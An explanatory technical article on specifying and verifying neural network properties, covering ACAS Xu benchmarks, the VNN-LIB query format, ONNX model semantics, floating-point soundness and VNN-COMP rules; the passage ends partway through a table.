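# Specification formats and languages for neural network properties

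## What it means to specify a property of a neural network

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove, by computer, that a trained neural network behaves in a stated way on every input from a stated set. Testing checks only the inputs that somebody tried. A proof requires a precise statement of what is to be proved. A *property* is a statement about a network's behaviour that is either true or false, such as "no input in this region is classified as class 2". A *specification* is a property written in a defined language. A *verifier* is a program that takes a specification and a network, and tries either to prove the property or to find a *counterexample*, an input that violates it.

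The field has converged on one competition and two file formats. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. VNN-LIB is the common format for the queries given to verifiers, and ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) is the file format for the networks themselves.

### The verification problem

A trained network with fixed weights is a function $f: \mathbb{R}^m \to \mathbb{R}^n$ that takes $m$ numbers and returns $n$ numbers. For an image classifier, the $m$ numbers are pixel values and the $n$ numbers are scores, one per class. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's values and applies a simple non-linear function to each sum. A very common choice is the ReLU, $\max(0, z)$, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

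Most properties that verifiers handle come in two parts. The *precondition* $P$ picks out the inputs of interest, and the *postcondition* $Q$ describes the acceptable outputs. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, state the verification problem as deciding whether

$$\forall x \in \mathbb{R}^m:\quad P(x) \Rightarrow Q(f(x)).$$

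The formula means that every input that satisfies $P$ gives an output that satisfies $Q$. It does not constrain the outputs for inputs outside $P$. It is also trivially true if no input satisfies $P$, so mistakenly setting an input's lower bound above its upper bound makes any property provable.

### ACAS Xu and its Property 3

The oldest benchmark in the field comes from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, which Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied in *Reluplex*. The system had stored its advice in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about running it on certified aircraft hardware, so developers tried replacing the table with 45 small networks that together take less than three megabytes. Earlier certification work on the system had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues argue that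 no number of simulations can rule out a fault in a continuous function.

Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the angle to it, its heading relative to one's own, and the speeds of both aircraft. Two more quantities, the previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values), determine which of the 45 networks runs. The network outputs a score for each of five advisories, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right.

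Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. Property 3 reads, in English: if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards one's own aircraft, the network does not advise "clear of conflict". Their appendix turns this into numbers, in feet, radians and feet per second:

$$1500 \le \rho \le 1800,\quad -0.06 \le \theta \le 0.06,\quad \psi \ge 3.10,\quad v_{\text{own}} \ge 980,\quad v_{\text{int}} \ge 960,$$

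where $\rho$ is the distance, $\theta$ the angle to the intruder and $\psi$ its relative heading. That is $P$. The postcondition $Q$ is that clear of conflict does not have the lowest score. (The networks receive these quantities in rescaled form, which brings difficulties of its own.)

That translation required a good deal of judgement. "Directly ahead" has become a cone of about 3.4 degrees to either side. At the stated speeds the aircraft close 1,800 feet in under a second, so the property covers only a small and very late part of the encounters that the English sentence describes. The heading condition is also asymmetric. Angles in this system run from $-\pi$ to $\pi$, so $\psi \ge 3.10$ includes intruders that deviate slightly to one side of head-on but excludes those that deviate equally to the other side, whose headings are near $-\pi$. The property also concerns a single advisory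 at a single moment. Whether two aircraft stay apart when a pilot or autopilot follows a series of advisories is a different kind of property, one that concerns a feedback loop.

### Why verifiers look for violations

A claim about all inputs is false exactly when there is one exception, so the verification problem has an equivalent reversed form:

$$\exists x:\quad P(x) \wedge \neg Q(f(x)).$$

Verifiers work with this form. A verifier takes a low-level *query*, which is a list of constraints, and searches for an input that satisfies all of them. For Property 3, the query consists of the ranges above plus four inequalities, which require the score for clear of conflict to be less than or equal to each of the other four scores. If any encounter meets all of these conditions, the property fails.

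The reversal is useful because anyone can check a proposed exception by running the network on it once, whereas looking at examples cannot establish a "for all" claim. Katz and colleagues use this in their proof that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, even when $P$ and $Q$ are only linear inequalities joined by "and". Finding an exception may still take very long in the worst case.

A query is *satisfiable* (sat) if a solution exists and *unsatisfiable* (unsat) if none does. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) write in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the competition's specifications define counterexamples, so a property holds when its specification is unsatisfiable. This is a convention between the people who write queries and the people who read results. Under the formal definition by Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) in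 *VNN-LIB 2.0*, a query is satisfiable if some input makes all its assertions true, whether the assertions describe a violation or the desired behaviour. If someone forgets to negate $Q$, the verifier checks whether any input in the region satisfies $Q$, instead of whether any input violates it. In the worst case, the network misbehaves on every input in the region, the verifier returns unsat, and the person who wrote the query takes this for a proof of safety.

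### How a verifier works, in outline

A toy network with one input $x$ and two hidden neurons computes $f(x) = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$. One property we could specify is that the output is at most 1 for every $x$ between $-1$ and $1$. This property holds because $f(x)$ is the absolute value of $x$.

The first technique, *bound propagation*, starts with the range of each input and computes a range for each later value. Here each hidden neuron lies between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. The upper bound of 2 is correct but too loose to prove the property, because the calculation ignores that the two neurons cannot both be large. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) calls such cases false alarms. The second technique, *case splitting*, addresses them. If $x \ge 0$, the second neuron is zero and the output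 equals $x$, so its upper bound is 1. If $x \le 0$, the first neuron is zero and the output equals $-x$, so the bound is again 1. Neither case contains a violation, so the query is unsat.

With $n$ ReLU neurons there can be $2^n$ cases, and a verifier's developers must find ways to avoid most of them. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 ReLUs each, yet the deepest nesting of splits that Katz and colleagues list for their ten properties is 69. The best tools in the 2026 competition still use branch and bound, which combines bound propagation with splitting.

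This machinery explains why verifiers accept only simple constraints. Bound propagation starts from a range for each input and compares its final bounds with a linear inequality on the outputs. Verifiers can handle an "or" by treating the alternatives one at a time. For example, Property 6 of ACAS Xu concerns intruders off to the left or off to the right, which gives two boxes of inputs to check. But a precondition such as "the image shows a pedestrian" doesn't provide these input ranges, so someone must first replace it with inequalities on pixel values.

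### What each answer is worth

When a verifier answers **sat**, it returns an input that the user can run through the network to check the answer. The VNN-COMP organisers ignore the outputs that a tool reports, recompute them from the input with fixed software, and put the burden of proof on the tool that claims a violation. Property 8 of ACAS Xu, for example, requires the network to advise either "weak left" or clear of conflict when the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left". Katz and colleagues found an input that violates this property. It confirmed a disagreement between the network and the original lookup table that simulations had also shown, and that the developers intended to remove by retraining.

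An **unsat** answer is the stronger claim because it covers the whole region, but it gives the user much less to check. Some verifiers can write a *proof certificate*, a record that a separate, simpler program can check. VNN-COMP does not yet require one, though Ladner and colleagues name this as a longer-term goal. Without a certificate, the user has to trust the tool, including its arithmetic. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their implementation, which used rounded floating-point numbers for speed, did not guarantee soundness. SobolBox, a 2026 entrant, estimates the range of outputs from samples and reports "unsat" if the estimate contains no violation. Its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound". The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one, but eight of the thirteen tools in the 2026 regular track still gave at least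 one answer that was wrong or lacked a counterexample.

A result of **unknown** or **timeout** leaves open whether the property holds. Unknown means that the method finished without deciding, for example because the tool has only loose bounds and no splitting. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant that searches for counterexamples and then tries only bound propagation, settled 92 of the 186 ACAS Xu instances in 2026. Timeout means that the method ran out of time. In 2017 Katz and colleagues ran out of time on Property 7 and on four of the 45 networks for Property 1. By 2026 three tools could decide all 186 instances on the same networks, with a limit of 116 seconds each, and found that the property holds in 139 and fails in 47.

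### Local robustness

ACAS Xu's properties depend on what the inputs mean. The most common property in the field does not. It goes back to the discovery that changes to an image too small for a person to notice can flip a classifier's decision. A network is *locally robust* at a reference input $\hat{x}$, with radius $\varepsilon$, if every input within that distance gets the same classification:

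$$\forall x:\quad \|x - \hat{x}\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \text{class}(f(x)) = \text{class}(f(\hat{x})).$$

The symbol $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ stands for the largest change in any single coordinate, so the precondition is a box in which each input may move by at most $\varepsilon$. Boxes suit bound propagation well, which is surely part of why the property is popular. The property is violated if any wrong class scores at least as high as the reference class, so with ten classes the query joins nine comparisons with "or".

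Cordeiro and colleagues give a variant in which the output vector may move by at most some $\delta$. This neither implies nor follows from the requirement that the predicted class stay the same. A tiny change in the scores can change the predicted class if two classes are nearly tied, and a large change can leave it the same if one class leads by a wide margin.

Local robustness concerns a network's behavior around one point. Katz and colleagues tested five points on one ACAS Xu network, using five radii for each. At the first point, they found counterexamples at radius 0.05 and proved robustness at 0.025. At the fifth, they proved robustness at every radius up to 0.1, taking six seconds for the smallest radius and about four hours for the largest. These results don't establish robustness around other points. They also don't show that the reference classification is correct, because a network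 that gives the same wrong classification throughout the region around $\hat{x}$ is still robust there.

### From requirement to verdict

Between what an engineer wants and what a verifier prints lie several separate objects, and different people or programs may produce each of them.

| Layer | What it holds | For Property 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The wish, in ordinary words | No "clear of conflict" when an intruder is dead ahead and closing |
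| High-level specification | The property in a language meant for people, from which a compiler generates queries | "For all encounters in this region, clear of conflict does not score lowest", with named quantities and units |
| Query | Constraints on the network's input and output numbers that describe a violation | The input ranges and four inequalities between scores |
| Model file | The network, in ONNX | One of the 45 networks |
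| Verdict | Sat with a counterexample, unsat, unknown or timeout | Unsat for all 42 networks tested in 2017 |

A user can skip the high-level specification and write the query directly, but must then work out the negation and arithmetic themselves. The model file is kept separate from the query so that, as Roy and colleagues explain, a verifier can work on the same file that runs in deployment instead of a copy of the network re-encoded inside the query. Because the query alone does not identify the network, a verdict applies to a pair of files. The model file may itself be a translation. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that verification applies to the ONNX version of the network, which may not match the trained original in every detail.

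The choice of networks is also part of the specification. For Property 3, Katz and colleagues left out three of the 45 networks, those for a previous advisory of "clear of conflict" and at least 60 seconds until loss of vertical separation. They presumably did so because "clear of conflict" can be sensible advice when the aircraft are at safely different heights. VNN-COMP runs Property 3 on all 45 networks, even though the English statement of the property is the same in both cases.

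Property 2 states that if the intruder is distant and much slower, clear of conflict never has the worst score. Katz and colleagues tested it on 36 networks and found counterexamples on 35. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn advisory they may keep advising a turn even though the intruder is far away. On review, this behaviour was judged acceptable. The verifier's results were correct, but the property had ruled out something the system was allowed to do.

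## VNN-LIB 1.0, the original competition format

Before 2021, most neural network verifiers had their own way of stating a property. *DNNV* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021) compared thirteen verifiers and found little overlap between the formats they could read. Two of them, Reluplex and Neurify, had properties written into their source code, so supporting a new kind of property meant changing the program. Researchers who wanted to try another verifier on the ACAS Xu networks had to convert the benchmark first, and different groups converted it into different formats. Nobody had reused Neurify's benchmark for a self-driving network, and the paper attributes this to the benchmark's format.

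*First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023) describes the first VNN-COMP, in 2020, as a friendly competition with little standardization. Eight teams ran their own tools on their own machines, which had from 4 to 40 processors, so the running times were not comparable. From 2021 the organisers ran every tool themselves and required ONNX files for the networks and VNN-LIB files for the properties.

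Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues published the paper describing VNN-LIB, *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (2023), only after two competitions had used the format. They call the competition's version preliminary. They hoped to repeat the success of shared formats in neighbouring fields, above all SMT-LIB, whose syntax they borrowed.

SMT-LIB is the input language of SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers, general-purpose programs that decide whether a logical formula about numbers, arrays and similar objects has a solution. A verification query is the same kind of problem. The notation is also easy for a program to read, because every expression is a bracketed list that starts with its operator. Cordeiro and colleagues place VNN-LIB 1.0 inside a fragment of SMT-LIB called QF_LRA (quantifier-free linear real arithmetic). "Quantifier-free"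 means that a file cannot contain "for all" or "there exists", and "linear" means that it cannot multiply two unknowns.

### A robustness query, line by line

Suppose a classifier takes two numbers and returns a score for each of three classes. At the reference input (0.5, 0.2) it predicts class 0, and someone wants to know whether it is locally robust there with radius 0.1. The query looks like this:

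```
; inputs
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const X_1 Real)

; outputs
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
(declare-const Y_1 Real)
(declare-const Y_2 Real)

; the box around (0.5, 0.2)
(assert (>= X_0 0.4))
(assert (<= X_0 0.6))
(assert (>= X_1 0.1))
(assert (<= X_1 0.3))

; another class scores at least as high as class 0
(assert (or
  (and (>= Y_1 Y_0))
  (and (>= Y_2 Y_0))
))
```

Text after a semicolon is a comment. Each `declare-const` line introduces one unknown number. By convention, names starting with X are the network's inputs and names starting with Y are its outputs, both numbered from zero. Each `assert` adds a constraint, and a solution must satisfy all of them. `(>= X_0 0.4)` means $X_0 \ge 0.4$, so the four bounds require each input to lie within 0.1 of its reference value.

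The last assertion describes the violation, $Y_1 \ge Y_0$ or $Y_2 \ge Y_0$, so a tie counts as one. Each `and` contains only one comparison and could be removed, but competition files are often written this way.

Nothing in the file connects the inputs to the outputs. An SMT solver given only this file could return "sat" by picking $Y_0 = 0$ and $Y_1 = 1$. The missing constraint is $Y = f(X)$, which a neural network verifier takes from the ONNX file that accompanies the query.

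For a network that computes $Y_0 = 2X_0$, $Y_1 = 3X_1$ and $Y_2 = 0.5$, the answer to the query depends on the radius. At the reference input the scores are 1.0, 0.6 and 0.5, so the network predicts class 0. At the corner (0.4, 0.3) they are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5, so it predicts class 1. The query is therefore sat, the corner is a counterexample, and the network is not robust at radius 0.1. At radius 0.05, $Y_0$ could not fall below 0.9 and $Y_1$ could not rise above 0.75, so the query would be unsat and the property would hold. The answer changes at a radius of 0.08.

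### Images and alternatives

Most networks take a tensor, an array of numbers with one or more dimensions, so the flat list of variables needs an agreed order. A 28 by 28 pixel greyscale image becomes `X_0` to `X_783`. Row-major order numbers the pixels along the first row, then along the second, and so on, so the pixel in row $r$ and column $c$ is variable number $28r + c$.

Demarchi and colleagues allow this "unrolled" numbering but recommend a notation with a separate index for each dimension. They call the unrolled order row-major, but their formula numbers the elements down the columns. In an array with two rows and three columns, the element in row 0 and column 1 is `X_1` in row-major order but `X_2` according to the formula. A developer who implemented the formula would constrain the wrong pixels and get no error message.

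Competition files use "and" and "or" in a restricted pattern: a list of alternatives, each a set of constraints that must all hold. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) describes this pattern as disjunctions over conjunctions. It covers properties with several input boxes, such as ACAS Xu's Property 6, and robustness queries with many wrong classes.

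### Instances and counterexamples

Bak, Liu and Johnson (2021), in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*, define a competition *instance* as a specification, a network and a timeout. Related instances form a benchmark, and their timeouts may total at most six hours. A benchmark of 100 robustness queries can therefore allow an average of up to 3.6 minutes per query.

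One of the verifier nnenum's rows in VNN-COMP's *vnncomp2021 results* lists an ONNX file for an ACAS Xu network, the query file `prop_2.vnnlib`, the verdict "holds" (that year's word for unsat) and a running time of 7.37 seconds. Four other tools also proved this instance, and six timed out.

In 2021 tools had no common format for returning a counterexample. When two tools contradicted each other, Brix and colleagues report, the organisers settled the matter by majority vote. That is an odd way to decide a mathematical question, and they dropped it in 2022, when they introduced a counterexample format modelled on VNN-LIB. A tool now pairs each variable with a value. For the toy network above, it would write:

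```
((X_0 0.4) (X_1 0.3) (Y_0 0.8) (Y_1 0.9) (Y_2 0.5))
```

The organisers now ignore the output values. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) report in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* that some tools omitted these values or gave values that differed from those of ONNX Runtime, the organisers' reference program. The rules did not cover these cases. The organisers put a second ranking, with penalties for bad outputs, in an appendix.

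Rounding caused a further problem. Until 2026 the organisers accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by a small fixed tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that loosening the constraints changes the question, because a query with no solution may then have one. One tool could prove a property while another returned a "counterexample" to it, and both could count as correct. Under the 2026 rules the input must satisfy its constraints exactly, but the outputs may violate theirs by up to 0.0001. A counterexample that relies on this tolerance earns full points but does not count against tools that answered unsat.

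In the toy example with radius 0.07999, the score for class 1 is 0.00005 below the score for class 0 at the worst corner. The network is therefore robust at that radius, but a tool that reported the corner as a counterexample would still receive its ten points. The organisers describe the rule as a compromise, and it at least prevents such a report from invalidating a proof.

### What the format left undefined

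VNN-LIB 1.0 never had a formal grammar, a set of rules that defines which files are valid. Every team had to write its own parser (the part of a program that reads the file), and Roy and colleagues say this produced mutually incompatible variants. In practice, an example parser script by Stan Bak, one of the organisers, took the place of a grammar. David Shriver describes his Python package *vnnlib* as accepting everything that Bak's parser accepted, and more.

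VNN-LIB 1.0 also followed SMT-LIB only loosely. *Verification of Neural Networks* reproduces a test file from the 2021 benchmarks that contains the bound `(>= X_0 -1)`. In standard SMT-LIB, minus one is `(- 1)` and `-1` is a name, so a strict parser would reject the file.

Even experts describe VNN-LIB 1.0 differently. Roy and colleagues write that version 2.0 has the same arithmetic operations as 1.0, but Ladner and colleagues include linear arithmetic constraints among the things 1.0 could not express. Perhaps Roy and colleagues are describing the notation, while Ladner and colleagues are describing what tools could be relied on to accept. Without a definition of the language, it is hard to say who is right.

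The lack of a defined meaning is more serious, because two people can read the same file in opposite ways. Demarchi and colleagues illustrate the format with an adaptive cruise control network that takes the car's speed, the relative speed of the car ahead and the distance between them, and outputs an acceleration. Their constraints give a range for each input and require the output to lie between −3 and 1, which is the *desired* behaviour. Since 2021, however, the competition has treated a file as defining a *counterexample*. A competition verifier would therefore look for an input with an acceptable acceleration, find one almost immediately, and report that the property fails.

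A formal meaning would also help people who never write a query by hand. Roy and colleagues point out that without one, nobody can prove that a verifier answers the query in the file, or that a program that generates queries has translated the user's property correctly. The lack of one also hinders proof certificates, since a certificate has to certify the answer to a precisely defined query.

Version 1.0 also gave users no way to specify whether a query was about real numbers or only the numbers that the deployed network can receive. The example file declares every variable as `Real`, but most networks compute with 32-bit floating-point numbers, which can represent only some real numbers. The closest 32-bit number to 0.3 is about 0.300000012, which lies just outside the box, so whether the corner (0.4, 0.3) is a legitimate input depends on which kind of number the user meant.

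The naming convention also limits a query to a single network with one input tensor and one output tensor, because it provides only X for inputs and Y for outputs. To compare two networks, or two runs of the same network, users had to merge the models into a single ONNX file before verification. Roy and colleagues object that the verifier then checks a different file from the one deployed, and that it cannot reuse bounds computed for one copy of a network when checking another.

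Finally, the files are long. Cordeiro and colleagues note that a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics needs a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB for a small image. Every input needs a declaration, a lower bound and an upper bound, so 784 pixels take 2,352 lines, not counting the outputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels would take more than 450,000. The file contains only the bounds computed from the reference image and the radius, not the image or radius themselves, so an error in that computation is hard to spot. Shriver's package can read compressed files and save a parsed query for later use, presumably because reading the files had become slow. Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, reports that the new version's parsers run between 2 and 1,000 times faster than those in some existing verifiers.

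### The case for a simple format

Ladner and colleagues, who list many of these faults, also say that version 1.0 is easy for every tool to parse. Its restricted pattern closely matches what verifiers compute. *ONNX & VNNLIB Support*, a documentation page for the verifier NNV, shows a single command that turns a file into a list of lower bounds, a list of upper bounds and a set of linear constraints on the outputs. A research group could write such a reader quickly and spend its time on the verification algorithm. Supporting a richer language with types and several networks would have been much more work for the teams in 2021, before anyone knew which features they needed.

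The common format also let more people take part. From 2022, people in industry could propose benchmarks without entering a tool, and an automated system could run every tool on them. The competition grew from five benchmarks in 2020 to twelve in 2022. The organisers also helped by standardising the hardware and the installation process, but they probably could not have run eleven tools automatically if each had needed its own translation of every property.

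The missing definitions probably did less harm inside the competition than they would have elsewhere. Participants discussed rules and benchmarks together each year, most queries followed the same few patterns, and a team whose parser failed on a file could ask someone for help, whereas an engineer outside that group has only the file and the verdict. The field has been slow to drop the old format. In 2026 every benchmark in the regular track came with a version 2.0 specification, but tools still fell back on the 1.0 file when they met a construct they did not recognise. The organisers aim to move fully to version 2.0 in 2027.

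## ONNX, the model file that every query depends on

A verifier reads the function $f$ from an ONNX file, so a mistake or ambiguity in that file can make the verdict wrong as easily as a mistake in the query.

### What the file contains

An ONNX file stores a network as a graph of *operators*, standard steps such as matrix multiplication or ReLU. The file is binary, so people need a viewer to inspect it. As text, the toy classifier from the previous section, with scores $2X_0$, $3X_1$ and 0.5, could look like this:

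```
opset    26
input    X : float32 [1, 2]
output   Y : float32 [1, 3]
weights  W : float32 [2, 3] = [[2, 0, 0], [0, 3, 0]]
         b : float32 [3]    = [0, 0, 0.5]
node 1   H = MatMul(X, W)
node 2   Y = Add(H, b)
```

Each tensor has an element type, here 32-bit floating point, and a shape. `W` has two rows and three columns. Nodes connect by name. The first node multiplies `X` by `W` and names the result `H`, and the second node uses `H`. The ONNX specification forbids cycles and requires each node to be listed after the nodes it depends on.

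The *opset* number in the first line identifies a version of the operator set, a snapshot of all operators and their meanings. Under the specification, later versions must not change the meaning of an operator once its status is "stable". VNN-LIB 2.0 queries omit the opset by design. Roy and colleagues want tools to read it from the model file, and to stop with an error if a query involves several models with different opsets. They add that people sometimes leave out the ONNX version when reporting verification results.

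ONNX has many uses besides verification, and some valid files do not define a single fixed function. A file may list a weight as one of the network's inputs, which makes the stored value a default that the caller can replace. A dimension may be a variable such as `N`, so the same file accepts batches of any size. Some operators generate random numbers. A statement about "all inputs" makes sense only after someone decides how to handle these cases.

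### The cost of keeping the network outside

SMT-LIB files contain the whole problem, and the SMT-LIB standard fixes what they mean. VNN-LIB's designers gave up both properties so that a verifier could check the same file that runs in deployment. Size is another reason to keep the network in a separate file. VGGNet16, a network in the 2026 competition, has 138 million parameters, which take about 550 megabytes even in binary form. A self-contained query would have to include each one as text, along with a formula for each neuron.

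The meaning of a query depends on the meaning of the operators in the model file. Roy and colleagues point out that ONNX has no formal semantics, so there is no mathematical definition of what every valid file computes, and that it keeps changing. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), which describes a system that passes specifications to many verifiers, counted 193 operators in mid-2025, and there were 201 by May 2026. Verifiers cannot easily keep up. CAISAR supports part of opset (operator set) 13, whereas ONNX reached opset 26 in April 2026 and opset 27 with the following version. By November, ONNX was already publishing development builds two versions further on.

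### What does "convolution" mean?

Convolution is the basic operation of most image networks. It slides a small filter across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. Cordeiro and colleagues found that ONNX's documentation in September 2024 defined convolution in a single sentence: "The convolution operator consumes an input tensor and a filter ...".

That sentence doesn't even specify whether the filter is reversed before multiplying. Mathematicians reverse it, but machine learning libraries do not. For the input (1, 2, 4) and the filter (1, 0, −1), the libraries compute $1 \cdot 1 + 2 \cdot 0 + 4 \cdot (-1) = -3$, while the mathematical definition gives 3. After a ReLU, the two results are 0 and 3. Practitioners know from experience with the libraries that ONNX follows the same convention. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the documentation for several other operators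 refers readers to NumPy, PyTorch or TensorFlow for the details.

Even the developers of ONNX Runtime, which VNN-COMP uses as its reference, have gotten ONNX's rules wrong. They had to fix one of their own test models when ONNX 1.22 began to reject convolutions whose input has fewer than three dimensions.

Other gaps concern the result of a computation. Dividing −7 by 2 as integers gives −3 if the program rounds towards zero and −4 if it rounds down. Fehlner (2026), in *ONNX v1.21.0 Released*, calls integer division a long-standing ambiguity, and the release notes for that version specify rounding towards zero.

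The notes for the next version, 1.22.0, describe a more worrying case, a correction to the attention operator. Attention, the central operation of language models, gives each pair of words a score. A mask sets the scores of forbidden pairs to minus infinity so that they have no influence. An optional step, the softcap, squeezes all scores into a limited range, such as −20 to 20. If a program applies the mask first, the softcap turns minus infinity into −20, and the forbidden word gains a tiny influence. The corrected operator applies the softcap first. A property such as "the output does not depend on the masked words" holds only in that order.

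It is unclear whether such corrections break the rule against changing stable operators, because the earlier wording was too vague to establish what the operator was supposed to do.

ONNX defines some operators exactly, as small graphs of simpler operators, but the simplest ones have only prose descriptions. According to *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025), a paper about putting networks on aircraft, these descriptions sometimes lack critical details. ONNX also has a reference implementation, but the 1.22.0 notes list several bugs in it. There are also tests for the operators, and ONNX Runtime 1.25.1 scored 85% on ONNX's *backend scoreboard* for May 2026. Some of the failures presumably come from missing features rather than wrong answers, since it supported 187 of the 201 operators.

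*TorchLean* (2026), a project that defines networks inside the theorem prover Lean, explains that small misunderstandings are especially dangerous in verification because the files still load and run, but the verifier checks a different property. Suppose someone stores `b` in the toy file as a column of three numbers instead of a plain list. `Add` then stretches both tensors to a common shape (broadcasting) and produces nine numbers instead of three. A tool that reads the first three as the scores gets 0 for class 2 instead of the intended 0.5. It could then "prove" that class 2 never wins, even though class 2 does win in the intended network at the input (0.2, 0.1), where the scores are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5. A declared output shape of `[1, 3]` would expose the mistake, but ONNX lets a file leave the exact dimensions open.

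### SONNX

In 2024 members of the ONNX community formed a working group, now called SONNX (Safe ONNX), to write a safety-related *profile*, a restricted version of the standard with tighter definitions. Critical Software, a member company, lists Airbus, Thales, the French research organisations ONERA and CEA, and the University of Minho among the other members in its announcement *Dependable AI*. The members want to use ONNX models in aircraft and other systems that need certification, where an engineer must show that the onboard software computes what the model describes. In *SONNX*, a talk at the DATE 2026 conference, Jenn stressed that the group does not want to diverge from the existing standard.

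The group works through the operators one at a time. An internship advertisement from IRT Saint Exupéry, *Élaboration d’un environnement de simulation d’applications LET distribuées* (2025), describes the steps. The intern first writes a careful description in ordinary language, then a formal specification in Why3, a system for proving programs correct. After the proofs, the intern generates C and OCaml code from the specification, tests it, and adds it to Aidge, a platform for running networks. The placement lasts six months and covers "a set" of operators.

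SONNX's *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, a public repository that accompanies a 2026 paper, contains finished examples, including addition and the sigmoid function. Each operator has an informal description in words, formulas and examples, which also lists the profile's restrictions. The formal specification has two levels. The abstract level defines the operator mathematically. For addition, roughly, each element of the result is the sum of the two elements in the same position. The concrete level is a program that works on arrays as C stores them, in row-major order. The proof shows that the program *refines* the abstract level, meaning that whatever the program computes is a result that the abstract level allows. Why3 then produces C code from the program.

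A second 2026 paper applies the same idea to whole graphs. If a network has two branches, a program may compute either one first, so the abstract level allows any order that respects the dependencies. The concrete level uses a particular order, and the proof shows that it always gives the same, correct result.

Critical Software suggests using the resulting code as a trusted reference for testing faster implementations. Such tests would catch many misreadings of an operator, but only for the inputs tested. The proofs cannot show that the abstract definition matches what PyTorch does when it trains the network, so a person still has to compare the two.

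SONNX has not yet released the profile, and Roy and colleagues note that the group had announced no release date as of 2026. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (August 2026) calls the approach promising but says that its practical value depends on qualified tools to import and export SONNX models and generate code from them. Qualified tools are those that have passed the checks required for aviation software. The helicopter project uses standard ONNX for now.

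### Real numbers and computer numbers

Exact definitions of every operator would still leave a further question open, because computers round. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits. Around $10^8$, neighbouring numbers of this kind are 8 apart, so adding 1 to $-10^8$ gives $-10^8$ again. The order of a sum therefore matters:

$$(10^8 - 10^8) + 1 = 1, \qquad 10^8 + (-10^8 + 1) = 0.$$

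ONNX does not prescribe how a program should run the model, so both results are legitimate. If a neuron adds these three terms and the property requires an output above 0.5, the property holds in one program and fails in another that uses the same file. Real programs differ in this way, for example because graphics processors split long sums into parts.

Many verifiers avoid the issue by treating the network as a function on real numbers, where the order of addition doesn't affect the result. VNN-LIB 2.0 allows this if the query declares its variables as `real`. A verifier is *sound* if it never proves a false property. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that verifiers described as sound are sound only for the idealised, full-precision network, and that this is the wrong target.

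In a 2020 paper, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard took image classifiers that a verifier had certified as robust around certain images, and found inputs inside the certified regions that the running networks misclassified. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Dániel Zombori and colleagues built networks with a backdoor that the verifier missed completely. These networks used numbers of very different sizes, as in the sum above, to lead the verifier to a wrong result. Adding tiny random changes to the weights defeated this attack, but the researchers expected others to be possible. The first result is perhaps more troubling for ordinary users, since nobody had tampered with those networks.

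One response is to verify the program instead of the model. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) observes that an ONNX file lacks the necessary implementation details. A few groups have therefore written the network as a program, usually in C, and applied software verification tools. The C code fixes the order of every sum, so whether the property holds has a definite answer. That answer applies only to this program, and a different compiler setting or a faster library may change the arithmetic again.

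Another way is to allow for every possible order. A classical result states that, whatever the order, a computed sum of $n$ numbers differs from the exact one by at most about

$$(n-1)\,u\,\sum_i |x_i|, \qquad u = 2^{-24} \approx 6 \times 10^{-8}.$$

A verifier can widen its bounds by this amount at each neuron. For 784 terms, none larger than 1, the margin is less than 0.04, which may be tolerable, though later layers can magnify it. For the three terms above, the margin is about 24. The widened range, from −23 to 25, contains both computed results but is too wide to prove that the output exceeds 0.5.

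Some tools now account for rounding. PyRAT's developers say that their tool, which came third in the 2026 competition, is sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses rounding in methods that rely on a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a network's output can change as its input changes.

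### How VNN-COMP 2026 judged counterexamples

Programs can produce outputs that differ in the last digits, so the competition allows a small tolerance when checking counterexamples. Under the 2026 rules, inputs must satisfy the query exactly, but outputs may miss by up to $10^{-4}$. The organisers computed the outputs with ONNX Runtime 1.26.0 in a fixed software environment. Ladner and colleagues classify an exact counterexample as "correct" and one that needs the tolerance as "correct with tolerance".

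The network from the first section, $f(x) = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$, shows how this works. For inputs between −1 and 1, its largest output is exactly 1. Suppose that a query describes a violation as an output of at least $t$, and that a tool submits one of two inputs:

| Threshold $t$ | True answer | Input 1, with output 1 | Input 1.0001, with output 1.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sat | correct | incorrect, input out of range |
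| 1.00005 | unsat | correct with tolerance | incorrect, input out of range |
| 1.0002 | unsat | incorrect | incorrect, input out of range |

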